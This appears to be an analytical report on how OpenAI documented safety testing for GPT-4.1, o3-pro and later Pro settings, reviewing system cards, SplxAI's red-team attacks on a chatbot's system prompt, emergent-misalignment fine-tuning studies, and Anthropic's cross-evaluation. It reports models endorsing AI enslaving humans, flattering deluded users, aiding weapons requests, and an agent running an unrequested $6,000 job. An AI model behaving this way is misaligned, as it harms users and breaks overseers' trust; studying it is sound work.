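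Scores from different documents are not always comparable. OpenAI's card for o3 gives both o3 and o1 a score of 0.97 on StrongReject. The card for GPT-4.5 gives o1 a score of 0.87, because it counts only the most effective attacks. Comparing o3's score in its card with GPT-4.1's score on the hub would therefore overstate the difference between the two models.

### What the hub leaves out

OpenAI calls the hub a "snapshot" and advises reading it alongside system cards and Preparedness assessments, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. The hub doesn't include Preparedness results, accounts of new red teaming for particular models, or findings from outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research. It covers only text, and OpenAI doesn't describe any of the tests as using very long inputs, although the million-token context window was one of GPT-4.1's main new features.

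Even for refusals, a system card includes more tests than the hub. The hub uses a standard set of requests and a harder one. For the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI also tested the model on toxic exchanges from a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and on innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

The hub has one advantage over a card: OpenAI can add scores after launch. Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that the company intended to update the hub with "major model updates". OpenAI probably did so at least once, since *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a description on a personal website, lists a variant of SimpleQA that the hub did not mention in May 2025. It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the page. The pledge also lets the company decide which updates are major, a problem it shares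 with the term "major deployments" in the Preparedness Framework.

### SplxAI's comparison with GPT-4o

SplxAI published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* on April 22, 2025. The firm sells security tests of AI products to businesses, so it had a commercial interest in finding problems. For the report, it built a chatbot that acted as an adviser for a fictional finance company. The system prompt (the chatbot's standing instructions) contained made-up secrets and detailed rules against revealing them, discussing other subjects or recommending competitors. SplxAI then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios in 11 categories, including data theft, phishing, profanity and harmful content.

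SplxAI tested three versions of the instructions. The first was written for GPT-4o, and both models used it unchanged. SplxAI says in one place that GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o, and in another that it was vulnerable to three times as many attacks. For the second version, staff made small edits to follow OpenAI's prompting advice for GPT-4.1. These edits made the results worse, and GPT-4.1 carried out nearly 30% of requests outside the chatbot's purpose, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o.

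SplxAI wrote the third version of the instructions from scratch for GPT-4.1, which then rejected most of the attacks. This suggests much of the difference came from the instructions. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally, and SplxAI thinks GPT-4o was better at inferring what a developer would not want. A developer can easily describe a chatbot's one job but cannot list everything else it should refuse.

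Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist who worked on the test, said the team took four to five hours to rewrite the prompt. He told CyberScoop that he expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI presented it as a successor to GPT-4o, and that many of them would probably keep their old instructions (*Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI's newest model release*).

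SplxAI published its system prompts but not its full list of scenarios, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. The test used only one fictional company. SplxAI also did not try the third prompt on GPT-4o, so the results don't show which model is safer when each has instructions that suit it.

Most of the difference between the models was in two categories, off-topic requests and "intentional misuse". SplxAI's examples of requests that GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted are writing tasks, programming, trivia and unit conversion. A bank would not want to pay for its chatbot to write a customer's homework, but these are ordinary reliability failures that would not seriously harm anyone. Leaking secrets would be more serious, though still far less serious than the catastrophic harms in the Preparedness Framework.

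A standard card would not have included this test, but its instruction hierarchy scores would have measured some of the same behavior. Developers might have learned from those scores that a user could persuade GPT-4.1 to break its rules. The scores would have been less likely to show that a prompt written for GPT-4o could stop working, since OpenAI normally tests each model on fixed sets of examples. A sentence of advice in the launch post would have helped more. SplxAI notes that OpenAI mentioned the need to adapt prompts only in a later post.

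When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its testing policy, the company referred to the parts of its new framework on "severe" harms and to a 2023 post about models more powerful than the industry frontier. That is a reasonable answer about catastrophic risk, but it does not address SplxAI's complaint that a business tool behaved differently from the one it replaced.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

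In February 2025, two months before GPT-4.1 came out, researchers reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on one narrow kind of bad behavior could change how it behaved much more widely, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One of them, Evans (2025), said the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 in an April 23 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues published the full results in Nature the following January, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained the models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that was not disclosed to the user. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, including some that praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave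 humans. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. GPT-4o gave no such answers without the extra training.

Training on the same insecure code did not produce the effect on ordinary questions when the user in the examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The researchers infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Evans suggested that secretly giving a novice dangerous code is unlikely behavior for a helpful assistant but likely for a malicious one, so each training step makes the model slightly more malicious. Since every example is bad, nothing in the training counteracts this change.

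Two later papers also compared GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) used the same insecure code and eight of the same questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and tested the models with and without an instruction to format answers like code.

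| Study and measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues: misaligned answers after training on insecure code | about 20% | about 50% |
| Costa and Vicente: alignment score before fine-tuning | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Costa and Vicente: after secure code | 95.7 | 93.6 |
| Costa and Vicente: after insecure code | 67.7 | 41.9 |
| Dubiński and colleagues: misaligned answers, 20% insecure code, code-like format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
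| Dubiński and colleagues: misaligned answers, 90% insecure code, code-like format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

GPT-4.1 did worse in every comparison involving insecure code. The three studies are not fully independent, because all three used the same code and Dubiński and colleagues include several members of the original team. But Costa and Vicente are a separate group, and they also found a large difference.

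*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) raises a possible objection. It compared open models of many sizes and found that those with better initial alignment lost more of it after training on insecure code, though it cautions that this may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general. The objection does not fit GPT-4.1 well, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had almost identical initial scores, and GPT-4.1 lost nothing when Costa and Vicente trained it on secure code.

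The difference may have more to do with ability. Betley and colleagues found a weaker effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and other researchers found that it mostly grew with model size. If ability explains the difference, GPT-4.1's result is probably a side effect of letting customers fine-tune a better model through the API, not a sign that OpenAI was careless with its safety training.

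The mixed-data experiments are closer to what might happen at a real company, where most of the code would be good but some would be flawed. With normal questions, the GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They did so more often when the question looked like the training data, so a company that tested its fine-tuned model only with ordinary chat questions could miss the problem.

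These findings fall short of showing severe harm. The training examples were synthetic, and Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The altered models still refused most openly harmful requests. The greater danger is that a fine-tuned assistant might give bad advice to someone who trusted it, or that an attacker might plant bad examples in a company's data.

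OpenAI would almost certainly not have reported this effect in a card for GPT-4.1. Its cards normally cover the model as released, and the Preparedness evaluations that use fine-tuning test for dangerous abilities rather than changes in character. The effect had also first been published only two months before launch. Outside researchers could discover it because they could use and fine-tune the model, and a card would have made little difference to them.

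### Anthropic's tests of misuse

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI described as the models powering ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, as is common when studying the models themselves. They published their results on August 27.

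Anthropic used its own Claude models to hold thousands of simulated conversations and score the results. It also ran an automated investigator on each model 50 times, with about 100 turns per run. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, the main conclusion about misuse was that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini cooperated far more readily than o3 or the Claude models. These three models gave detailed help with simulated requests about making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often when the simulated user did little more than ask.

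This is the most worrying published result about GPT-4.1, and the only one here that directly concerns mass-casualty harm, but it is less alarming than it sounds. The models often had system prompts that encouraged them to comply, which a developer using the API could have set but an ordinary ChatGPT user could not. OpenAI's monitoring might also have stopped a real attacker. Anthropic itself cautioned that many of the routes to misuse might not be possible in practice, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A long, detailed answer about weapons can also be wrong.

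Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, and it used its own models as graders. However, it rated o3 as better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did not dispute the finding on misuse. OpenAI replied that the results broadly matched its own efforts to reduce disallowed content, and that GPT-5, released earlier in August, was much better in this area.

A second finding was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users. All the models sometimes endorsed the delusions of simulated users who seemed mentally unwell. According to the summary, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, usually after initially pushing back. This could badly hurt a vulnerable person, but it isn't one of the catastrophic risks in OpenAI's framework, and the hub had no test for it when it opened.

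A system card like the one OpenAI published for o3 and o4-mini would have shown GPT-4.1's weakness to jailbreaks but might have missed how readily it helped with misuse without a jailbreak. In that card, o4-mini scored 0.99 on human-written jailbreaks and 0.96 on StrongReject, nearly the same as o3. Yet Anthropic put o4-mini in the same group as GPT-4.1 and found o3 much more cautious, a difference that a reader of the card would not have expected. Long conversations and permissive system prompts seem to bring out behavior that OpenAI's standard tests miss.

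### Whether GPT-4.1 posed a new frontier risk

OpenAI justified the missing card by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and later that it did not surpass o3 in intelligence. None of these tests contradicts either statement. SplxAI tested whether a chatbot stayed on its assigned task, the fine-tuning studies measured how fine-tuning changed the model's character, and Anthropic tested what the model was willing to do. No result shows GPT-4.1 doing something dangerous that o3 could not do.

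But comparing GPT-4.1 only with o3 is incomplete, because o3 was much harder to misuse. GPT-4o was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4.1 but clearly weaker at science and programming. GPT-4.1 could therefore raise the risk in practice without any new frontier capability, a possibility that OpenAI's explanation did not address.

For biology, the increase was probably small, because developers could already use GPT-4.5, which was also easy to jailbreak and did slightly better on science questions. Biology results for GPT-4.1 might have been inconclusive anyway. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* argues that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

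GPT-4.1's cybersecurity risk is less settled. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 low risk in this area partly based on its results in hacking competitions, but GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4.5 at repairing software. Running the same competitions with GPT-4.1 would have directly tested whether its improved programming also made it better at hacking.

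## o3-pro and the argument from a shared underlying model, June 2025

OpenAI launched o3-pro on June 10, 2025 without a full system card. It justified this by saying that o3 and o3-pro share an underlying model (the trained network), and it referred readers to the o3 system card for safety information. OpenAI had defended the missing card for GPT-4.1 partly by saying that the model did not surpass o3 in intelligence, but it could not use that argument for o3-pro, which it advertised as better than o3.

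### The launch

o3-pro is the Pro setting of o3. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it replaced o1-pro in ChatGPT for Pro and Team subscribers on the day of the launch, and developers got it through the API. It could search the web, run Python code and analyze files, which usually made it slower than o1-pro. OpenAI recommended it for hard questions that were worth a wait of a few minutes. Some people waited much longer. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *o3 turns pro* (2025), quotes users whose answers took between 13 and 26 minutes.

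o3-pro cost developers $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*. This was ten times the price of o3. Willison (2025) recorded that OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80% the same day, from $10 and $40 to $2 and $8. But o3-pro was 87% cheaper than o1-pro, so many more developers could afford a Pro setting.

OpenAI again tested the models on single attempts and under its stricter four-out-of-four rule. The figures in the table come from *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’* (Johnivan, 2025). The Codeforces figures are ratings, as in chess.

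| Test | o1-pro | o3 | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics, one attempt | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| AIME 2024, four out of four | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond, science, one attempt | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| GPQA Diamond, four out of four | 74% | 67% | 76% |
| Codeforces, programming, one attempt | 1707 | 2517 | 2748 |
| Codeforces, four out of four | 1423 | 2011 | 2301 |

o3-pro led o3 by only three percentage points on single attempts in mathematics and science, but by nine or ten under the stricter rule. Human testers preferred its answers to o3's 64% of the time. OpenAI ran o3 at medium reasoning effort for the single-attempt comparison, so o3 on its high setting might have closed some of the gap.

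Outside tests gave mixed results. Mowshowitz's review quotes the operators of LiveBench, a public benchmark, who found that o3-pro scored no higher than o3 overall and far lower on programming tasks that require tools. On a word puzzle benchmark run by Lech Mazur, o3-pro scored 87.3% and o3 79.5%, but o3-pro improved very little on his test of how often models invent facts.

### The o3 system card

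OpenAI covered safety in one sentence of the release notes, writing that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and that "full safety details" were therefore in the o3 system card.

OpenAI (2025) had published that card on April 16, 55 days earlier. It covers o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and has no results for o3-pro. OpenAI revised the web version twice. In July 2025 it replaced the results for freelance programming tasks, and in April 2026 it added tests of how easily a monitor can follow o3's reasoning. Neither revision added results for o3-pro.

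The Safety Advisory Group found that o3 was below the High threshold in all three tracked categories of the Preparedness Framework, though not by the same margin in each.

In biology, a model crosses the threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of this, and that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, every version of o3 scored below the 54% that PhD scientists reached by consensus. One version, with web access and no refusal training, at least matched the median scientist's 42%.

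In cybersecurity tests, o3 solved 89% of high-school hacking tasks, 68% of college tasks and 59% of professional ones, far more than o1 at every level. But it could not complete either of two simulated network attacks unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution as code. In tests of AI self-improvement, o3 scored 18% on reproducing published AI research, and OpenAI concluded that it did poorly on realistic, open-ended work.

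### The case for relying on the o3 card

OpenAI did not elaborate on its one sentence, but there is a good argument behind it. If o3 and o3-pro are the same network, they have had the same training, including training to refuse harmful requests, and contain the same knowledge. Filters that check a finished answer should also work equally well however the model arrived at it. One such filter, for biological and chemical dangers, caught 305 of 309 unsafe conversations that red teamers produced in about a thousand hours of work.

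Users could also approximate o3-pro by running o3 many times themselves. For the price of one o3-pro answer, a developer could buy ten o3 answers of the same length and pick the best. One user quoted in Mowshowitz's review thought 20 prompts to o3 were better than o3-pro, except for "some really advanced specific stuff". Anyone assessing o3 therefore has to consider people who run it many times, whether or not OpenAI sells a product that does this for them.

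The Preparedness Framework supports this view of what an assessment is for. OpenAI wrote that it tests models to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before deployment. If its tests of o3 succeed in this, o3-pro cannot exceed the capabilities they measured, because anything o3-pro does is something the o3 network can do. A commenter on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 LessWrong post about later Pro settings, gave a similar account of OpenAI's position, in which the tests should establish that a model is safe even when someone malicious builds software around it, so OpenAI's own software should not need separate tests.

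### What Brundage and Mowshowitz replied

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". OpenAI had made the same point to the US government in 2023.

Brundage did not think o3-pro was especially dangerous. He suspected that it belonged at the same Preparedness level as o3, and said he would not be very concerned if AI capabilities were going to stop there. He objected to OpenAI's process. The company might have skipped a full assessment because the results would have been similar and its staff were busy with other launches. If so, he thought, it should say that, because careless habits become more dangerous as models improve.

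Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI could release o3-pro without a card if it explained why. He suggested three possible explanations:

- OpenAI had already tested o3 with much more computation per answer, so the card effectively covered o3-pro.
- The Preparedness team had tested o3-pro and found no important difference from o3.
- Only subscribers paying $200 a month could use o3-pro, so it did not count as a release.

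He rejected the third explanation, which did not fit the facts anyway, because Team subscribers and developers also had access. He guessed that the second was roughly true. But he pointed out that the framework relies on test results, and that o3-pro's results were presumably different from o3's, so he wanted "o3-pro on those charts."

OpenAI's sentence in the release notes partly meets Brundage's demand because it gives a reason, but it leaves out whether the company tested o3-pro. The phrase "full safety details" is also an overstatement, because the o3 card doesn't include how o3-pro arrives at its answers, how often it refuses, or whether the biology filter covers it.

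### Where the argument works

There is little reason to doubt that o3-pro used the same network as o3. OpenAI said so outright, which it had not done as clearly for o1-pro, and it ran a final set of automated tests on the versions of o3 it was about to launch. Willison noted that the June price cut was for "the very same model", so developers were apparently still using the o3 that OpenAI had tested in April.

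Even with the same underlying model, o3-pro may not refuse the same requests as o3, because the way a Pro setting chooses among attempts can also affect refusals, as with o1-pro. A filter on the final answer would limit the harm if OpenAI applied one to o3-pro.

Whether the tests of o3 cover o3-pro's abilities depends largely on how many attempts those tests allowed. The tests in the o3 card used different methods. The software repair score in the table is for a version of o3 that had not been trained to refuse requests.

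| Test | How OpenAI counted attempts | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking competitions | Success in any of 12 attempts | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks, unaided or with hints | Success in any of 12 attempts | Neither attack completed |
| Repairing real software faults | Average success of single attempts | 71% |
| Reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff | Single runs | 44% |
| Reproducing AI research papers | Single attempts | 18% |

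The argument is strong for the two hacking tests because, as with o1 and o1-pro, a setting that only picks one of up to 12 ordinary attempts cannot score higher than the score for 12 attempts.

o3-pro could exceed this ceiling if it reasoned for longer on each attempt, or combined several failed attempts into a new answer that worked. OpenAI attributed o3's improvement in hacking partly to its ability to make use of long runs, which suggests that more reasoning might help further. LiveBench's finding that o3-pro was worse at programming with tools suggests the opposite, since hacking tasks also require tools. Only a test of o3-pro could settle this.

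A score from single attempts is much weaker evidence of what heavy sampling can achieve. o3's published score of 44% on reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff is consistent with very different results over 12 runs. If o3 had an independent 44% chance on every run of every task, at least one of 12 runs would succeed 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.56^12). If it always succeeded on the same 44% of tasks and failed the rest, 12 runs would do no better than one.

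Even so, the argument probably holds for AI self-improvement, because o3 was so far from the High threshold. A High model would help OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. o3 did well on interview questions and short, clearly specified tasks but poorly on longer ones. Gains like o3-pro's three points in mathematics and science would not make up that difference.

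### Where it breaks down

Biology is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. The company had called its models "on the cusp" of the High threshold, so a modest improvement might have mattered. OpenAI gave o3 repeated attempts at the hacking tests, but its written account of the biology tests does not mention any. It also called its results a lower bound that longer runs might exceed, as it had in the o1 card. Such results can still cover a stronger setting if they are far below the threshold, but the biology results were not.

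The o3 card contains evidence that a model's biology scores can change even when the underlying network stays the same. With web access, the o3 version that OpenAI planned to launch scored 7% higher on questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in publications. OpenAI tested it with and without the web because the difference could affect the assessment, and the same reasoning applies to a Pro setting.

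Imitating o3-pro is also harder in biology than in programming. An attacker who asks o3 for ten hacking programs can run them all and keep one that works, but a novice who asks for ten laboratory procedures cannot tell which is correct without expert knowledge or months of experiments. A majority vote would not help much, because ten long procedures will seldom agree in every detail. The High threshold concerns novices, and if OpenAI's method is good at recognizing the best answer, it supplies the judgment they lack.

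Outsiders could not check how good the method was, because OpenAI had not disclosed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* later described the equivalent setting as parallel test-time compute, but in June 2025 the company said only that o3-pro was designed to think longer. The LessWrong commenter suggested imitating the method by having a second model pick the best of several answers, but noted that OpenAI's API does not reveal the model's reasoning, so nobody outside the company could reproduce the method exactly. An independent group could still have paid for access to o3-pro and tested it directly, although the version on sale would have refused many of the most relevant questions.

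None of this shows that o3-pro had reached High. The framework sets no test score for High, and the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence. o3-pro's small gain on GPQA suggests that its biology results would have been similar to o3's. The released o3 also consistently refused to help plan a biological attack. But the rating mattered because a High model would have needed stronger protections and a Safeguards Report, which the framework did not require for o3.

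OpenAI had recently published addenda for two other versions of o3. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), dated May 16, covers the version behind Codex, a programming agent. It includes new scores for refusals and jailbreaks and the Safety Advisory Group's decision that the model was below High. A week later, OpenAI (2025) published a five-page addendum for the version behind Operator, the agent that uses a web browser.

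OpenAI had given both versions extra training, so their networks differed from o3's. That is a reasonable basis for treating o3-pro differently. But the Operator addendum also argued that the new version kept o3's ratings because it was a variant of o3 with little additional training. OpenAI reran the biology tests to check this. It reported in a single sentence, 18 days before it launched o3-pro, that the Operator version did worse than o3, which made the inherited rating safe. o3-pro was stronger than o3 on the benchmarks OpenAI published, so its inherited rating needed a check more than the Operator version's did.

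## How Pro settings were documented from GPT-5 onward

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, 58 days after o3-pro, and this time it covered the Pro setting in the system card. OpenAI named the setting gpt-5-thinking-pro and listed it as the successor to o3-pro. It described the setting as gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, with parallel test-time compute. This meant that the setting made several attempts at once, which OpenAI had not said about o1-pro or o3-pro. OpenAI still did not explain how the setting turned those attempts into one answer.

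### Biology tests of GPT-5 Pro

OpenAI treated ordinary safety tests and biology tests differently. It did not rerun tests such as those for refusals and jailbreaks on the Pro setting because, it wrote, the gpt-5-thinking results were "strong proxies." OpenAI had made the same shared-model argument for o3-pro, but this time it said explicitly which tests it had skipped. Miles Brundage had asked for this kind of disclosure in June.

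OpenAI tested Pro on biology, explaining that parallel compute can raise scores on some tests and that gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold. Although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High as a precaution, with or without parallel compute.

That decision lowered the stakes of the Pro results. OpenAI was going to apply High safeguards to both settings whatever Pro scored.

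OpenAI showed the individual scores in charts, and in the text it compared the models as a group with human experts. The third test in the table covers tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people seldom write down.

| Test | Expert baseline | Models' results | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems with images | 22.1% (median expert) | All above the baseline | Not given |
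| Errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All below both baselines | ChatGPT agent with web access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All between the two baselines | o3 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | gpt-5-thinking one point above o3 | gpt-5-thinking |

Pro was not the best model on any of the last three tests. Even with extra attempts, it did not outscore the older o3 on tacit knowledge or its own standard version on unpublished procedures. This supports the "strong proxies" claim, at least for tests of knowledge. A model that hasn't learned an obscure fact will probably get it wrong on every attempt, so more attempts add little.

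Cybersecurity may be different. OpenAI ran its simulated network attacks on gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not on Pro. The smaller model completed one attack without help in two of its trials, while gpt-5-thinking completed none. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because it worked longer on each attempt. If so, Pro, which uses more computation, might also have done better. Leaving Pro out was probably harmless in August 2025, because OpenAI judged that even the smaller model's results fell well short of a significant risk.

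### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. The system cards it published on those dates were for the standard models. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking in its introduction, and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only GPT-5.4 Thinking in its own.

OpenAI wrote in both introductions that its safety approach was much the same as for earlier models in the series. These sentences are about safeguards rather than testing, though a generous reader could take them to include the "strong proxies" statement from August, when OpenAI made an exception for biology.

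There is a reasonable case for not repeating the biology tests. OpenAI continued to treat its models as High in biology, and the GPT-5.4 card applied that rating to "this launch", which is broad enough to include the Pro setting released the same day. Once a model has High safeguards, a somewhat better score makes no difference unless it approaches Critical, the next level, which for biology concerns helping experts develop new threats.

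This argument does not work for GPT-5.2 Pro in cybersecurity. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, so GPT-5.2 did not have them. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released between the two, as High. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15 simulated attacks, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12.

GPT-5.2 Pro may therefore have been close to the High threshold in cybersecurity, as GPT-5 Pro had been in biology, but without the safeguards. By OpenAI's reasoning in August, this was a good time to test the Pro setting separately. Unlike GPT-5 Pro's biology scores, a high score for GPT-5.2 Pro could have changed which safeguards the model needed.

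### The accidental $6,000 test

In March 2026, Parv Mahajan and a co-author published a post on the forum LessWrong about the missing Pro results, a problem they had found by accident. While evaluating the safety of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, they wanted to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that was helping them, ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000.

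Without tools, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% on the part of LAB-Bench that tests reading scientific figures, about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools. Mahajan and his co-author looked for an official score to check this against and found no safety-relevant results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

They argued that OpenAI had released a leading AI system without publishing safety test results at least twice. They estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro led the world in some areas of biology for about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5. They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system available for biology research, planning cyberattacks and operating a computer. They inferred this from its published scores on general benchmarks, and acknowledged that the evidence was weakest for programming.

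They did not expect GPT-5.4 Pro to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content would cover it too. They worried more about the precedent and the lost information. If Pro turned out to be much better at tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, researchers would want to revise their forecasts of when AI would become dangerous. On this view, a system card is useful to outsiders even when its results don't affect the developer's decision to release.

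The LAB-Bench score is only weak evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon, because reading figures is an ordinary research skill. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't isolate the effect of the Pro setting, because the two systems run on different networks. The reported "quite a high uplift" over what was expected from GPT-5.2 Thinking is more relevant.

Mahajan and his co-author had also written that nobody seemed to have raised the problem before. A reader pointed them to OpenAI's sentence about o3-pro, and one of them replied with the passage about proxies in the GPT-5 card and the objections Brundage and Mowshowitz had made in 2025. Mahajan and his co-author corrected the post, apologized for not searching harder, and acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro.

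They had originally left open whether Pro was a separate model, but now accepted that it was probably "fancy scaffolding", meaning software that runs the Thinking model several times and uses the results. One of them conceded that "leading system" described GPT-5.4 Pro more accurately than "leading model". Another reader thought the post's opening could mislead people into believing that GPT-5.4 had no system card at all.

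These concessions weaken the claim that OpenAI had released an untested model, but they don't explain the missing results. Mahajan and his co-author pointed out that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 Pro because extra computation could raise its scores. Outsiders could not tell whether the same reasoning applied to GPT-5.4 Pro, or whether OpenAI had tested it privately. Without direct evidence, Mahajan and his co-author were willing to bet that OpenAI had not run internal tests as thorough as those in the Thinking card.

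They recommended that an existing organization set up a team of one to three people to test leading systems soon after release. Cost is an obstacle, since they had spent $6,000 on one set of biology tasks.

### The rule in the GPT-5.5 card

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and this time it explained its policy on testing Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model run with parallel test-time compute, and OpenAI says in the introduction to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it usually treats the standard model's safety results as applying to Pro too. OpenAI tests Pro separately when it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

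This is much clearer than OpenAI's sentence about o3-pro. OpenAI explains what Pro is, why most of the tests cover only the standard model, and when it makes an exception. But it doesn't say how large an effect must be to count as material, and it has to predict the effect before deciding whether to measure it. Its predictions are easiest to trust where the standard model is far from a threshold.

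The table shows the biology results for which OpenAI discussed Pro separately. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 30.97 | 32.32 | 39.26 | A gain of 30 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Below 80 | Below 80 | 81.67 | 80 |
| DNA design | 12.82 | 13.82 | 16.5 | 80 |
| Protein binding | 3.46 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 50 |

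### Biochemistry and tacit knowledge

The biochemistry test covers subjects such as chemical reactions, protein structures and the effects of mutations. These skills don't directly help someone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI expects them to correlate with skills that do. The company decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would require further investigation.

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 Thinking by 1.35 percentage points, and the Pro setting added another 6.94 points, about five times as much. On this test, at least, GPT-5.5 was a poor proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro. The critics could fairly ask why a new model should get a full set of tests when a new setting, which can make a bigger difference, usually does not.

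OpenAI subtracted one model's score from the other's and found that Pro's total gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was 8.29 points, still far below the 30 that would trigger an investigation. Relative to GPT-5.4 Thinking's score, however, the gain was 27%, which is close to the limit. OpenAI's arithmetic makes clear that it meant percentage points, but a rule for deciding when to investigate should state this explicitly.

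The choice of baseline probably makes GPT-5.5 Pro's gain look larger than it was. The test is supposed to estimate how much risk a model adds to what people can already use, which in April included GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI gave no biochemistry score for GPT-5.4 Pro, but if parallel compute had helped that model by a similar amount, GPT-5.5 Pro would have been only slightly better.

On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80%, and Pro scored above it, at 81.67%. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, according to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, so Pro answered 49 correctly, one more than the experts' 48. With so few questions, luck alone could easily move a score by five points.

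Refusals also make the comparison harder, because a model may decline to answer questions that sound dangerous, which lowers its score even though it may know the answers. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% without this adjustment and 90% with it. OpenAI wrote that earlier models had also scored above 80% with the adjustment, and that the test may have become too easy to be useful.

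Even so, this was the only result in the table where the two settings fell on opposite sides of a threshold. For a model rated just below High, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have had to consider whether such a result called for stronger safeguards. GPT-5.5 already had those safeguards in biology, so the result did not change them. Such a result would have mattered more for o3-pro in June 2025, because OpenAI had rated o3 below High but described its models as "on the cusp".

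### The two design tests

The DNA and protein tests were more relevant to the decision about GPT-5.5 Pro because OpenAI used them to look for Critical capability, the only new biology level that Pro could reach.

In the DNA test, GPT-5.5 Pro designed sequences meant to bind strongly to proteins that control genes. OpenAI compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and would have been concerned if the model won 80% of the time. It won 16.5% of the time, or about 15 more wins than GPT-5.5 in 550 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

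In the protein test, the model saw five very similar proteins designed to attach to the same target. Only one worked, and the model had to identify it without knowing how many worked. The standard model almost never succeeded, and Pro never did. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so the models were probably naming several proteins or none. Both scores are too close to zero to show whether parallel compute makes much difference to this skill.

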